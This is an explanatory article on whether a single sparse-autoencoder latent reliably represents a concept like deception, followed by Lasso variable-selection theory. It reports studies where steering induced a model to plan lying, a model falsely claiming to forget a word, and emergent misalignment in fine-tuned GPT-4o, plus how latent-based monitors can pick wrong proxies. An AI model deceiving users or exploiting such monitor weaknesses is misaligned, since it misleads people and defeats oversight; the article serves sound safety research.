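# Can a single learned feature be trusted as a model's representation of a concept?

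## What does it mean to say that one learned feature represents a concept?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal states of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites each internal state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Many of these directions respond to something a person can name, such as French text, the Golden Gate Bridge or a bug in code, and researchers often call such a direction the model's "feature" for that concept. When the concept is deception, refusal or harmful intent, the feature looks useful for safety because a developer could monitor it while the model runs, or turn it up or down. Whether developers can trust it for these uses depends on how researchers found it and what they mean when they say it "represents" the concept.

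### From an activation to a handful of latents

A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes each token through a stack of layers. At any given layer, the model's working state for a token is a vector of numbers, often thousands of them, called the activation. A person learns little from reading these numbers one by one. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a model represents more concepts than the vector has numbers, so it gives each concept a direction and lets the directions overlap a little. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still class this as a hypothesis about large models. Even so, it is a large part of the case for using sparse autoencoders (SAEs).

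An SAE has two halves. The encoder takes an activation x and computes one number for each of the SAE's units:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here wᵢ is a learned list of weights, bᵢ is a learned offset, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. The decoder rebuilds the activation from those numbers:

x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

where dᵢ is the direction belonging to unit i and c is a constant vector. Each unit is a latent (many papers say "feature"). It has one fixed direction dᵢ and, on each input, its own activation fᵢ(x), which is a single number. A latent fires when that number is above zero. The full set of directions is the dictionary.

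Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained their SAEs to minimise the following quantity, averaged over a large sample of text:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the error in the reconstructed activation. The second term penalizes latent activity with weight λ, which pushes most latents to exactly zero on most tokens. Some newer designs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest latents for each token.

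A toy case shows the arithmetic. Let activations have four numbers and let the SAE have eight latents, with c equal to zero. On some token the activation is (2.1, 0.9, 1.4, 0.5). Five latents stay at zero and three fire:

| Latent | Direction | Latent's activation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 2.0 | (2.0, 0, 0, 0) |
| 5 | (0, 0.6, 0.8, 0) | 1.5 | (0, 0.9, 1.2, 0) |
| 7 | (0, 0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0.5 | (0, 0, 0.3, 0.4) |
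| Sum | | | (2.0, 0.9, 1.5, 0.4) |

For latent 5, the encoder has weights (0, 0.6, 0.8, 0) and an offset of −0.16, so it computes 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 1.4 − 0.16 = 1.5. The rebuilt vector differs from the true one by 0.1 in three coordinates, a squared error of 0.03. Setting latent 7 to zero would lower the penalty by 0.5λ but raise the squared error to 0.30, so keeping it active gives a lower total loss as long as λ is below 0.54.

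Real dictionaries are far larger. Templeton and colleagues trained three, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model. On average, fewer than 300 latents fired on each token, and the rebuilt activations explained at least 65% of the variance in the real ones, so the dictionaries missed up to about a third of the variance in that layer. Training makes no reference to concepts and produces only a numbered list of directions, which people name afterwards.

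### Picking a latent for a concept

To find a latent for harmful intent, a researcher collects positive examples (requests that show an intent to harm) and negative ones (requests that don't). The researcher runs each example through the model and the SAE and records how strongly each latent fires, usually as an average or a maximum over the example's tokens, then uses a formula to compute one score per latent from these records. The researcher keeps the highest-scoring latent, reads the passages in a large text collection on which it fires most strongly, and writes a label that fits them. Often a language model drafts the label.

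The selection rule is the procedure that picks the latent, and four scores are common. The difference in mean activation is the latent's average activation on the positive examples minus its average on the negative ones. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a test suite for SAEs, uses it to find the latents for a given concept. The difference in firing rate compares how often the latent fires in each group, regardless of how strongly. *SAEBench* compares firing rates on biology papers and ordinary encyclopedia text to find latents to suppress so that a model "unlearns" hazardous biology.

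To measure single-latent accuracy, researchers set a threshold on one latent, count every example above it as positive, and compare these predictions with the labels. The related F1 score balances the share of positive predictions that are correct against the share of true cases found. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026), selecting units by F1 nearly matched an exhaustive search on small synthetic problems, but required more units.

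L1-penalised logistic regression instead scores all the latents together. It models the probability that an example is positive, using one coefficient βᵢ per latent. Its training loss includes a penalty λ Σᵢ |βᵢ|, which sets most coefficients to exactly zero. A latent that repeats information from another tends to get a coefficient of zero, even if it would score well alone. This method is the classification version of the Lasso, a penalised linear regression, and statisticians have a detailed theory of when such a penalty keeps the right variables.

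The rules can disagree on the same data. Suppose we test three latents on 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. Latent A fires at strength 12 on 60 harmful requests and 5 harmless ones. Latent B fires at strength 4 on 90 harmful requests and 15 harmless ones. Latent C fires on all 200 requests, at strength 8 on 95 harmful and 5 harmless ones and at strength 2 on the rest.

| | Difference in mean activation | Difference in firing rate | Best single-latent accuracy |
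|---|---|---|---|
| Latent A | **6.6** | 55 points | 77.5% |
| Latent B | 3.0 | **75 points** | 87.5% |
| Latent C | 5.4 | 0 points | **95%** |

Each column has a different top latent, though no one has made a mistake. Readers can't see this if a paper reports only the top latent under one rule. Something similar happens with real units. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) compared two of these rules on data in which the concepts were correlated. L1-penalised regression chose better units when the classifier could use only a few, but the difference in means generally did better once the limit reached between five and ten.

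Classifiers of this sort are called probes. A dense probe is a linear classifier trained on the full activation vector, while a k-sparse probe may use only k latents, and a 1-sparse probe only one. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) developed sparse probing for neurons, the model's built-in units, in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*. Finding the best set of k latents exactly is hard because even a modest dictionary of 16,384 latents contains about 10¹⁹ sets of five. Most people therefore rank latents one at a time and take the top k. Karvonen and colleagues test one, two and five latents but concentrate on one, since a one-to-one match between concept and latent is the easiest for a person to interpret.

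### The safety-relevant latents of Claude 3 Sonnet

The best-known examples date from May 2024, when Templeton and colleagues reported a collection of "safety-relevant" latents in Claude 3 Sonnet. Their search was mostly informal. They gave the model a prompt about the concept and looked at which latents fired most strongly, or they used several prompts, kept the latents that fired on all of them, and discarded those that also fired on "negative" prompts. Even one word can leave several latents to choose from. On "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the five strongest latents were one for that bridge, one for the word "bridge" in several languages, one for phrases containing "Golden Gate", one for the word in the names of particular bridges, and one for famous landmarks. In a single case, they fitted a linear classifier to the latents using a small labelled dataset of secure and vulnerable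 code. This led them to 1M/570621 (latent 570,621 of the one-million dictionary), which fires on security holes.

Other latents in the collection responded to backdoors in code (34M/1385669), sycophantic praise (1M/847723), the development of biological weapons (34M/25499719), treacherous turns (34M/29589962) and secrecy (1M/268551). The researchers then clamped some of the latents, holding each at a multiple of its highest observed value while the model ran. Clamping is a form of steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by adding or removing a latent's direction. When they clamped the security-hole latent to five times its maximum, the model wrote code with a buffer overflow, a classic security bug. Clamping the secrecy latent to the same multiple led the model to write a plan in its scratchpad to lie to the user.

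In one of their small experiments, a user asks Claude 3 Sonnet to forget a word, and it replies that it has, although its architecture gives it no way to do so. Clamping a latent for internal conflicts and dilemmas (1M/284095) to twice its maximum made the model reveal the word and say that it could not forget it. Clamping a different latent, for openness and honesty (1M/560566), also produced a truthful answer. This dictionary therefore has several candidates for a single "deception feature": these two latents, neither of which is labelled "deception", and the secrecy latent, which can induce lying.

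Templeton and colleagues warned against reading much into the existence of such latents. A model trained on human writing has been trained on many stories of betrayal and killer robots, so we should expect something inside it to respond to them. They distinguished knowing about lies from being able to lie, and both from actually lying. They wrote that their work "does not show that any features are actually useful for safety".

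### Three claims in one sentence

"This latent is the model's deception feature" can be a claim about detection, storage or behaviour. Papers easily switch from one of these claims to another, but each needs different evidence.

As a claim about detection, the sentence means that the latent fires when the text is deceptive and not otherwise. Labelled examples can test both parts of this claim. Templeton and colleagues measured specificity, meaning how reliably the concept is present when the latent fires, by having another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about a thousand firings per latent on a four-point scale. For the four latents they checked, strong firings nearly always matched the label. They had more trouble measuring how often a latent fires when the concept is present, which is the rate that matters most for catching deception.

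The claim about storage is stronger. It is that the latent is the unit in which the model itself keeps the concept and from which later layers read it. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) uses three philosophical conditions for representation: the internal state carries information about the thing, the system uses that information, and the state can be wrong. *Use and usability* (2026), a review covering neuroscience and computer science, makes a point related to the second condition: information that an outside observer could decode may not count as a representation if it never reaches other parts of the system. Because a representation can be wrong, when a deception latent fires on an honest message, labels alone can't show whether the latent is a poor detector of deception or an accurate record of the model's own misreading of the message.

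A model also need not store each concept in a single unit. Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs, yet Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. The model may hold the information about the others in combinations of latents, much as latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York State" would together pick out New York City. Barez and colleagues define a feature as something both predictive of a concept and causally relevant to it, and add that a direction satisfying this definition may be only one of several structures in the model that do so.

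The claim about behaviour is that raising or lowering the latent changes what the model does, and the evidence for it comes from intervening on the latent. Barez and colleagues suggest checking whether removing the latent removes the concept from the model's responses, whether switching on that latent alone produces the behaviour, and whether the effect is limited to the concept.

A later safety study by OpenAI researchers, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), relied mainly on this kind of evidence. The team examined GPT-4o after fine-tuning on narrow bad material, such as insecure code or wrong car-maintenance advice, had made it malicious in unrelated conversations. They ranked 2.1 million latents by how much their average activation rose after the fine-tuning, kept 1,000 candidates, steered the model with each, and selected the ten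 that controlled the misbehaviour most strongly. A "toxic persona" latent ranked first among the ten, and the team proposed monitoring it as an early warning. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the approach on four open-weight models and could both raise and lower misalignment by steering single latents.

In the OpenAI study, the latents that changed most were not the ones with the most control over the behaviour. Wang and colleagues number each latent by how its rise in activation ranks against the others, and the toxic persona latent is #10. None of the latents ranked above it made the final ten, and the others that did ranged from #31 to #573. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) give a general reason to expect such gaps, which is that scores from observing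 a model do not, in general, determine what an intervention on it will do.

Steering a model successfully with a latent doesn't prove the storage claim either. Clamping a latent to many times its normal maximum puts the model in a state that ordinary text may never produce. When Templeton and colleagues clamped a latent for hatred and slurs to twenty times its maximum, the model's output alternated between racist abuse and expressions of disgust at that abuse. They noted that the model would not necessarily say such things when running normally.

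### Two ways the pick could have come out differently

Even for someone who cares only about detection, the choice of feature depends on luck in two ways. The first is which kinds of examples the labelled dataset contains. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of looking for a unit for "is a politician". If the examples are all names of people, some politicians and some not, a unit that fires on any political content will do as well as one for politicians. If the negative examples are random words, a unit for people in general will do nearly as well, because few random words refer to people who are not politicians. Both datasets look reasonable, but each gives a high score to a different wrong unit. The second source of luck is sampling noise. The chosen latent has the highest of perhaps a million scores, all estimated from the same few hundred examples, so when several latents score almost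 the same, a new sample can change their order.

The dictionary is the other source. Its latents depend on its size, training text and sparsity penalty, and on the random seed that sets its starting weights, all of which are fixed before any labels are used. For the same layer of the same model, Templeton and colleagues found a single "San Francisco" latent in their one-million-latent dictionary, two in the four-million one and eleven narrower ones in the largest. Barez and colleagues report that even two runs that differ only in their seed can produce substantially different dictionaries. A latent can therefore outscore the others by a wide margin on every labelled sample anyone tries and still have no close counterpart in another dictionary.

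Both matter a great deal to someone building a monitor, a program that reads a model's activations while it runs and raises an alarm. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) points out that such a program reads activations the model computes anyway, adds almost no computation, and can finish before the first token of the reply. Monitors on SAE latents are already used outside the laboratory. Mallagundla and Patel (2026), in *Train on prefill, monitor at decode*, cite one that detected personal data in live traffic at Rakuten, though they say it is contested whether latents are better inputs for a classifier than the raw activation.

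A monitor that reads only one latent has no other signal to correct that latent's errors. Suppose the harmful requests in the labelled sample mostly mention weapons and the harmless ones mostly concern cooking. The selection rule may well return a latent for weapons. This latent will pass a test on held-out examples from the same collection, but in use it will miss a request for help with fraud and flag a question about medieval siege engines. Better negative examples would expose this problem, but the monitor would still depend on one SAE's dictionary. Its threshold, its label and all the evidence that it works apply only to one latent in that SAE. A developer who retrains the SAE, for instance because the model has changed, has to search again and may find no match.

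The two risks also need separate checks. To test how much the choice of feature depends on the sample, researchers can draw new labelled examples while keeping the dictionary fixed. To test how much it depends on the dictionary, they have to train more dictionaries on the same model and search each one with the same labels, which takes much more compute.

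## When does sparse regression pick the right variables?

More labelled examples reduce the noise in every latent's score, but even with unlimited data, correlations among the latents can make a selection rule converge on the wrong one. Statisticians have worked out fairly exactly when this happens for the Lasso. Their theory covers variables of any kind, such as genes or survey answers, but it assumes that a short list of right variables exists, which is doubtful for latents.

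### Good predictions from the wrong variables

Suppose we have n examples, each with an outcome y and p variables. For a dictionary, y is the concept label and xⱼ is the activation of latent j. Suppose also that the outcome follows a linear model,

y = Σⱼ βⱼ xⱼ + noise

in which most of the coefficients βⱼ are zero. The support is the set of variables whose coefficients are not zero. These s variables are relevant and all the others are irrelevant, however strongly they correlate with y. The Lasso estimates the coefficients by choosing the numbers bⱼ that minimise

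(1/2n) Σ (y − Σⱼ bⱼ xⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ |bⱼ|

where the first sum runs over the examples. It selects the variables whose bⱼ is not zero.

When λ is very large, every bⱼ is zero. As λ falls, variables enter the model one at a time, producing a series of solutions called the Lasso path. Hesterberg, Choi and colleagues (2008), in *Least angle and ℓ1 penalized regression*, explain that the variable most strongly correlated with y enters first. For a yes-or-no label, a latent's covariance with the label is proportional to its difference in mean activation between the two groups. So if we first scale all latents to equal variance, the first latent to enter is also the one with the largest difference in means. Without this scaling, a latent that fires at strength 12 incurs a smaller penalty than one carrying the same information at strength 4, because it needs a smaller coefficient.

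The Lasso can predict y well without finding the support. Van de Geer and Müller (2012), in *Quasi-Likelihood and/or Robust Estimation in High Dimensions*, review the guarantees for prediction. With a suitable λ, the squared prediction error is of order s log p / n, while someone who already knew the support could achieve s / n. Not knowing which variables matter multiplies the error by about log p, which is 9.7 for a dictionary of 16,384 latents. The prediction guarantee requires a fairly mild limit on correlation between variables, but recovering the support requires a much stricter condition.

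Picking the right variables also takes a larger penalty than predicting well does. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2006), in *High-dimensional graphs and variable selection with the Lasso*, proved this for a simple case in which y correlates with one variable and all the others are independent noise. They set the penalty λ to the value that gives the best predictions on new data. As the sample and the number of variables grow, the probability that the Lasso selects the wrong set approaches 1, because it includes noise variables alongside the relevant one. Cross-validation, the usual way to choose λ, estimates this same value. A sparse probe tuned for accuracy will therefore tend to include latents unrelated to the concept, even if a single latent fully captures it.

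### Deriving the irrepresentable condition

Raising λ keeps out independent noise variables, but it may not keep out variables that correlate with the relevant ones. To see why, take the ideal case of unlimited data and no noise, with every variable at unit variance. Let gⱼ be the covariance between xⱼ and the residual, which is y minus the current prediction. Moving bⱼ away from zero by a tiny amount δ, in the direction that helps, lowers the error term by |gⱼ|δ and raises the penalty by λδ. At the Lasso solution no such move can pay, which gives two optimality conditions:

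- if bⱼ = 0, then |gⱼ| ≤ λ;
- if bⱼ ≠ 0, then gⱼ = λ sign(bⱼ).

Suppose the Lasso has found exactly the right variables with the right signs. Let β₁ be the true coefficients of the relevant variables and b₁ their estimates. Let Σ₁₁ be the matrix of correlations among the relevant variables, and Σ₂₁ the matrix of correlations between the irrelevant variables and the relevant ones.

1. The irrelevant variables have zero coefficients, so the residual consists only of what the penalty has shaved off the relevant ones. Its covariances with the relevant variables are Σ₁₁(β₁ − b₁), and by the second condition these equal λ sign(β₁).
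2. Solving for the shaved-off part gives β₁ − b₁ = λ Σ₁₁⁻¹ sign(β₁).
3. The residual's covariances with the irrelevant variables are Σ₂₁(β₁ − b₁), which is λ Σ₂₁ Σ₁₁⁻¹ sign(β₁).
4. By the first condition, none of these may exceed λ in absolute value. Dividing by λ leaves |Σ₂₁ Σ₁₁⁻¹ sign(β₁)| ≤ 1 for every irrelevant variable.

With noisy data, the Lasso needs the quantity to stay below 1 by a margin. This requirement is called the irrepresentable condition. In *Sharp thresholds for high-dimensional and noisy recovery of sparsity*, Wainwright (2006) derives it with the noise terms included.

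The final line does not depend on the penalty λ. When the condition fails, no choice of penalty or amount of data makes the regression pick the right variables.

Each row of Σ₂₁ Σ₁₁⁻¹ contains the coefficients from regressing one irrelevant variable on all the relevant ones. The condition adds up these coefficients after flipping the sign of each one whose matching entry in β₁ is negative. An irrelevant variable passes if the relevant ones cannot represent it too well, hence the condition's name.

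Meinshausen and Bühlmann called the condition "neighbourhood stability" in their work on finding which variables in a network connect directly. *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso* (Zhao and Yu, 2006) stated it for ordinary linear regression, gave it its present name, and showed that it is sufficient and almost necessary for the Lasso to find the true model. *The adaptive lasso and its oracle properties* (Zou, 2006) also derived a necessary condition and pointed out that in some settings the Lasso fails however much data it gets.

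### An irrelevant variable that beats both relevant ones

A small example shows how little it takes to break the condition. Let y = x1 + x2, where x1 and x2 are uncorrelated. A third variable, x3, has no coefficient in the model but correlates 0.6 with each of the other two. All three have unit variance. Since x1 and x2 are uncorrelated, Σ₁₁⁻¹ changes nothing, and the condition for x3 is

0.6 × 1 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.2

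which is above 1. The Lasso cannot recover the support {x1, x2}.

Searching for the single best variable also picks the wrong one. The covariance of x3 with y is 1.2 and the standard deviation of y is √2, so x3 correlates 1.2/√2 = 0.85 with y. The correlation for x1 or x2 is 1/√2 = 0.71. Ranking the variables by their individual correlations with y therefore puts the irrelevant x3 first, and a larger sample makes this wrong ranking more certain.

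We can solve the optimality conditions by hand for each penalty:

| Penalty λ | Coefficient of x1 and of x2 | Coefficient of x3 | Share of variance left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.20 | 78% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.50 | 52.5% |
| 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 13% |
| 0.07 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.5% |

The Lasso selects only x3 when λ is between 1.2 and 0.7, and all three variables when λ is below 0.7. As λ falls further, the coefficient of x3 shrinks in proportion to λ but reaches zero only when λ does. In the last row, the selected set is still wrong even though the predictions are nearly perfect.

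The regression uses x3 because this lowers the total penalty on its coefficients. Each unit of coefficient on x3 replaces 0.6 units on x1 and 0.6 on x2, so it adds λ to the penalty and removes 1.2λ. The replacement also adds some error, because x3 contains a part unrelated to y, but when the coefficient on x3 is small, this error is smaller than the reduction in the penalty.

The condition depends on the signs of the true coefficients as well as on the correlations. If y were x1 − x2, the same sum would be 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, and the Lasso would leave x3 out. The sizes of the true coefficients don't affect the condition, but they do affect which variable ranks first. With y = 3x1 + x2, the strongest single variable is x1, so a one-variable search succeeds. The sum is still 1.2, however, and x3 enters the Lasso path second, ahead of x2.

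Javanmard and Montanari (2013), in *Model Selection for High-Dimensional Regression under the Generalized Irrepresentability Condition*, analyse the general version, with *s* uncorrelated relevant variables and one irrelevant variable that has correlation *a* with each of them. Once *a* exceeds 1/*s*, the Lasso includes the irrelevant variable with high probability. When all the coefficients are equal, 1/*s* is also the point at which that variable becomes the best single predictor. With ten relevant variables, the threshold is 0.1. If *a* is 0.2, the irrelevant variable has a correlation of 0.63 with *y*, while each relevant variable has a correlation of only 0.32. A check for highly correlated pairs of predictors would find nothing, because no two have a correlation above 0.2.

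In a dictionary, the counterpart of x3 is a proxy latent, which predicts the concept only because it correlates with the latents that carry the concept. Suppose one latent fires on talk of weapons, another on talk of fraud, and a third on a furtive tone common to both. If the labels depend on the two topics, the third latent may well score highest, and a researcher who reads its top examples will find many harmful requests.

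### The case of one relevant variable

If only x1 is relevant, then Σ₁₁ is the number 1 and Σ₂₁ is a list of the other variables' correlations with x1. The irrepresentable condition becomes |ρⱼ| < 1, where ρⱼ is the correlation between xⱼ and x1. It requires only that no other variable be perfectly correlated with x1.

Ranking the variables one at a time works here too. If y = βx1 + noise, and the noise is unrelated to every variable, then the correlation of xⱼ with y is ρⱼ times that of x1 with y, so every other variable scores lower than x1. If a concept is one latent, a researcher with enough data will therefore find it by picking the latent with the highest correlation. If the concept is spread over several latents, the same procedure can return a proxy, and the researcher can't tell from the score which case applies.

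Sparse regression can need a lot of data to pick the right latent when others are close to it. Suppose the right latent, x1, correlates 0.7 with the label and 0.99 with a rival latent. The rival then correlates 0.693 with the label, and with 200 examples and normally distributed variables, it will have the higher sample correlation with the label about one time in six. The requirement on the noise is also easy to violate. If most of the harmful examples in a dataset happen to mention weapons, the part of the label that x1 leaves unexplained will correlate with a weapons latent, and more examples of the same sort won't help.

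Meinshausen and Bühlmann show that even with several relevant variables, an irrelevant one causes no trouble if all its links to them run through just one. Regressing it on the relevant variables then gives a single nonzero coefficient, which is below 1. A concept spread over five latents in a dictionary therefore still satisfies the condition if each latent has its own set of near-copies. Trouble arises when an irrelevant latent overlaps with several relevant ones at once.

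### How strong the signal and how large the sample must be

The irrepresentable condition only keeps the irrelevant variables out. The Lasso must also keep the relevant ones in, and for that their coefficients have to be large enough. Step 2 of the derivation gives the amount by which the penalty shrinks each coefficient, so a relevant variable is safe if

|βⱼ| > λ × |entry j of Σ₁₁⁻¹ sign(β₁)|

This is the minimum-coefficient, or beta-min, condition. When the variables are uncorrelated, it reduces to |βⱼ| > λ, and the Lasso drops variables with smaller coefficients. Gauraha and Parui (2016), in *Constraints and Conditions*, work through this case with a slightly different scaling of the penalty.

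The penalty λ must be large enough to exclude irrelevant variables that match the noise by chance. Among p such variables, the largest chance covariance with the noise is about σ√(2 log p / n), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Zhang and Huang (2008), in *The Sparsity and Bias of the Lasso Selection in High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, note that false selections rise sharply once λ falls below this level, at least for uncorrelated variables. A relevant coefficient therefore has to exceed roughly the same threshold to be selected. For 16,384 latents, the threshold is 0.31σ with 200 examples and 0.14σ with 1,000. For 34 million latents, it is 0.42σ and 0.19σ. Making the dictionary two thousand times larger raises the threshold by only about a third, while using five times as many examples cuts it by more than half. Changing the method would not help much, since according to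 Javanmard and Montanari no test can reliably detect coefficients far below σ/√n.

Wainwright found how many examples the Lasso needs. For independent, normally distributed variables, it recovers the support with probability approaching 1 if

n > 2s log(p − s) + s + 1

and with probability approaching 0 if n is below that threshold. He checked the formula in simulations with 128, 256 and 512 variables, running 200 trials at each setting. The success rate climbed from near zero to near one around the predicted point, and the climb was steeper for the larger problems.

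For a dictionary of 16,384 latents, the threshold is about 103 examples if five latents are relevant and about 1,020 if fifty are. With 34 million latents, it is about 180 and 1,790. These requirements are modest, but they assume independent variables, and latents are not independent. For correlated variables, Wainwright gives a sufficient number of examples that grows with 1/ε², where ε is the margin by which the irrepresentable condition holds. At a margin of 0.1, that number can be a hundred times larger than at a margin of 1.

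The irrepresentable condition can easily hold by only a thin margin. Fan, Ke and Wang (2016), in *Factor-Adjusted Regularized Model Selection*, simulated 100 examples of 200 variables, ten of them relevant, with the same correlation ρ between every pair. With all ten coefficients positive, the irrepresentable quantity is 10ρ / (1 + 9ρ), which is 0.91 at ρ = 0.5 and 0.99 at ρ = 0.9. It never reaches 1, so the condition always holds. But as ρ rose towards 0.95, false variables entered the path early, and the paper concluded that there is little hope of finding the exact support anywhere on the path when variables are highly correlated.

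Unrelated variables can also be correlated in a sample by chance. In *A Selective Overview of Variable Selection in High Dimensional Feature Space*, Fan and Lv (2009) drew samples of 50 examples, with either 1,000 or 10,000 independent variables, and recorded the largest correlations. These were strong enough that a couple of unrelated variables could stand in for a relevant one. The Lasso selects variables using only the correlations in the sample, and a few hundred labelled prompts are a small sample when there are tens of thousands of latents.

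### False picks among independent variables

Su, Bogdan and Candès (2015) show in *False Discoveries Occur Early on the Lasso Path* that, even with strong signals and independent variables, the reliability of the Lasso's list depends on how many variables are relevant. They simulated 1,010 examples of 1,000 independent variables, gave 200 of the variables a coefficient of 4, and set the noise to a standard deviation of 1. With a signal this strong, ordinary least squares ranks all 200 relevant variables above the other 800 almost every time.

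Over 100 repetitions, the Lasso selected on average about 32 relevant variables before the first false one. In every repetition, a false variable entered before the Lasso had found 44% of the relevant ones. At least 22 false variables entered before the last relevant one, and in some repetitions as many as 54 did.

Su and colleagues attribute the problem to shrinkage. While λ is large, the penalty shrinks every relevant coefficient below its true value, so part of the real signal stays in the residual. This leftover signal acts like noise relative to the irrelevant variables, and with 200 relevant variables there is so much of it that some irrelevant variable will match it by chance. The problem therefore occurs even when the data contain no noise. Su and colleagues also prove that when the relevant variables make up a fixed fraction of the total, there is a curve of best possible trade-offs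 between missed and false variables that no choice of λ can beat. Methods that penalise the number of variables without shrinking the coefficients can avoid the problem, but they require a search over subsets that is infeasible for a dictionary.

This is consistent with Wainwright's result. For 1,000 variables with 200 relevant, his formula requires about 2,875 examples, and the simulation had only 1,010. His result describes cases where the relevant variables' share of the total shrinks toward zero as the number of variables grows, while Su and colleagues' describes cases where that share stays fixed. Su and colleagues argue that theirs predicts practical cases better, even fairly sparse ones such as 18 relevant variables among 1,000.

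For someone who wants a single latent, the finding is less worrying than the paper's title suggests, because the first few variables on the path in that simulation were usually relevant. It matters more for a list of fifty "deception latents" from a penalised regression, which may contain false members even if the latents barely correlate. When the latents do correlate, as in the x1, x2, x3 example, even the first latent selected can be wrong.

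### What "right" means when there is no true support

All of this assumes that a linear combination of a few variables generates y, but a person doesn't label a prompt as harmful that way. The usual replacement for the true coefficients is the best linear approximation, which is the set of coefficients that would minimize average squared error given unlimited data. Meinshausen and Bühlmann define their target this way. These coefficients exist however the labels were produced, so we can call a latent relevant if its coefficient is not zero.

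Under this definition, relevance depends on what else is in the dictionary. In the example y = x1 + x2, if the SAE never learned a latent for x1, the best linear approximation from the remaining two variables gives x2 a coefficient of 0.44 and x3 a coefficient of 0.94. So x3 is irrelevant only as long as both x1 and x2 are available. Since SAEs miss some concepts, a latent may be relevant in one dictionary and irrelevant in another, even when the model and the labels are the same. Relevance also depends on the mix of examples, because the correlations depend on that mix.

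A more awkward case arises when two sets of variables predict y equally well. Gauraha and Parui use a design with four uncorrelated relevant variables and a fifth that has the same correlation ρ with each. The irrepresentable condition holds only if ρ is below 1/4. At ρ = 1/2, the fifth variable is half the sum of the other four. If y is the sum of the four, it is also twice the fifth, and no amount of data would let us distinguish the two descriptions. The Lasso returns the fifth variable alone because one coefficient of 2 incurs a smaller penalty than four coefficients of 1. It would be odd to call this a mistake, since both descriptions are correct.

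Another difficulty with a large dictionary is that hardly any coefficient in the best approximation will be exactly zero. The support is then close to the whole dictionary, so recovering it would be useless. Zhang and Huang propose instead looking for a short list of variables that includes all those with large coefficients and leaves little of the outcome unexplained. They prove that the Lasso can achieve this under a condition on correlations that they consider less restrictive in practice. Van de Geer and Müller describe a similar trade-off for prediction, in which the Lasso does about as well as the best compromise between a small approximation error and few variables.

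The best choice of variables depends on how many are allowed. For y = x1 + x2, the best pair is {x1, x2}, which explains all of the variance, but the best single variable is x3, which explains 72% against 50% for x1 or x2. The best pair therefore doesn't include the best single variable, a possibility that Hesterberg and colleagues give as a reason to prefer an exhaustive search to adding variables one by one. If the variables are latents and y is a concept, x3 is the best single latent for predicting the concept, but it isn't one of the latents that carry it, and the result of a 1-sparse probe can't show that it isn't.

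Concept labels are usually yes or no, so researchers use logistic regression instead of linear regression. Van de Geer and Müller show that the irrepresentable condition still applies, except that each example is weighted when computing the correlations. The weight is π(1 − π), where π is the model's true probability that the example is positive. An example with π = 0.5 gets a weight of 0.25, and one with π = 0.99 gets about 0.01, so borderline examples have the most influence on whether the condition holds. Two latents that fire together on every blatant request for a bomb recipe can still count as weakly correlated if one often fires without the other on ambiguous requests. Latents can also be weakly correlated across the whole dataset but strongly correlated on borderline examples. An unweighted correlation matrix won't reveal either case.

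The weights depend on the unknown coefficients, so nobody can check the condition before fitting the model. The theory also requires that no example's probability of being harmful be too close to 0 or 1. If a handful of latents separates the harmful from the harmless prompts perfectly, the unpenalised coefficients grow without limit and there are no true values to recover. This can easily happen with a few hundred clear-cut examples.

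### Remedies and their costs

This failure comes from penalising all coefficients alike, so one remedy is to penalise them differently. Zou's adaptive Lasso first roughly estimates each coefficient, then runs the Lasso with a separate penalty λwⱼ|bⱼ| for each variable, where wⱼ is 1 divided by the size of the rough estimate (or a power of it). Variables with smaller rough estimates are therefore penalised more heavily.

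In the example, least squares on a decent sample might give rough estimates of 1, 1 and 0.1 for x1, x2 and x3. The weights are then 1, 1 and 10. With these weights, the condition for x3 becomes 1.2 < 10, so the adaptive Lasso leaves it out.

The result depends on the rough estimate. With more latents than examples, least squares has no unique solution. Zou also suggests ridge regression, which penalises squared coefficients and tends to spread weight over correlated variables. In the example, adding a ridge penalty of ¼Σbⱼ² to half the mean squared error gives first-round estimates of 0.51, 0.51 and 0.39, and the second round narrowly excludes x3. Doubling that penalty gives 0.39, 0.39 and 0.37, and the second round includes x3. One-at-a-time scores are an even worse starting point, because x3 has the highest score and so gets the lowest penalty. Javanmard and Montanari point out that the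 guarantee for the adaptive Lasso covers only a fixed number of variables with an ever-growing sample. A large dictionary with a few hundred prompts is nearly the opposite case.

Thresholding starts with the variables the Lasso selects and drops those with small coefficients. In the Gauss-Lasso, the version Javanmard and Montanari study, we run the Lasso, refit the selected variables by ordinary least squares, and keep the s variables with the largest coefficients, where s is the number of relevant variables. In our example, the Lasso selects x1, x2 and x3 at any λ below 0.7, the refit gives coefficients of 1, 1 and 0, and keeping the top two yields the right answer. In the general version of the example, with s relevant variables, the Gauss-Lasso works for correlations up to nearly 1/√s, while the plain Lasso fails beyond 1/s. The limit rises from 0.5 to about 0.71 for two relevant variables,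 and from 0.1 to 0.32 for ten.

The drawback is that someone has to supply s, or a cutoff in its place, and for a concept like deception nobody knows how many latents to expect. The first draft also has to contain all the relevant variables. If we stop the Lasso at one variable, the draft is {x3}, and refitting cannot add the missing variables.

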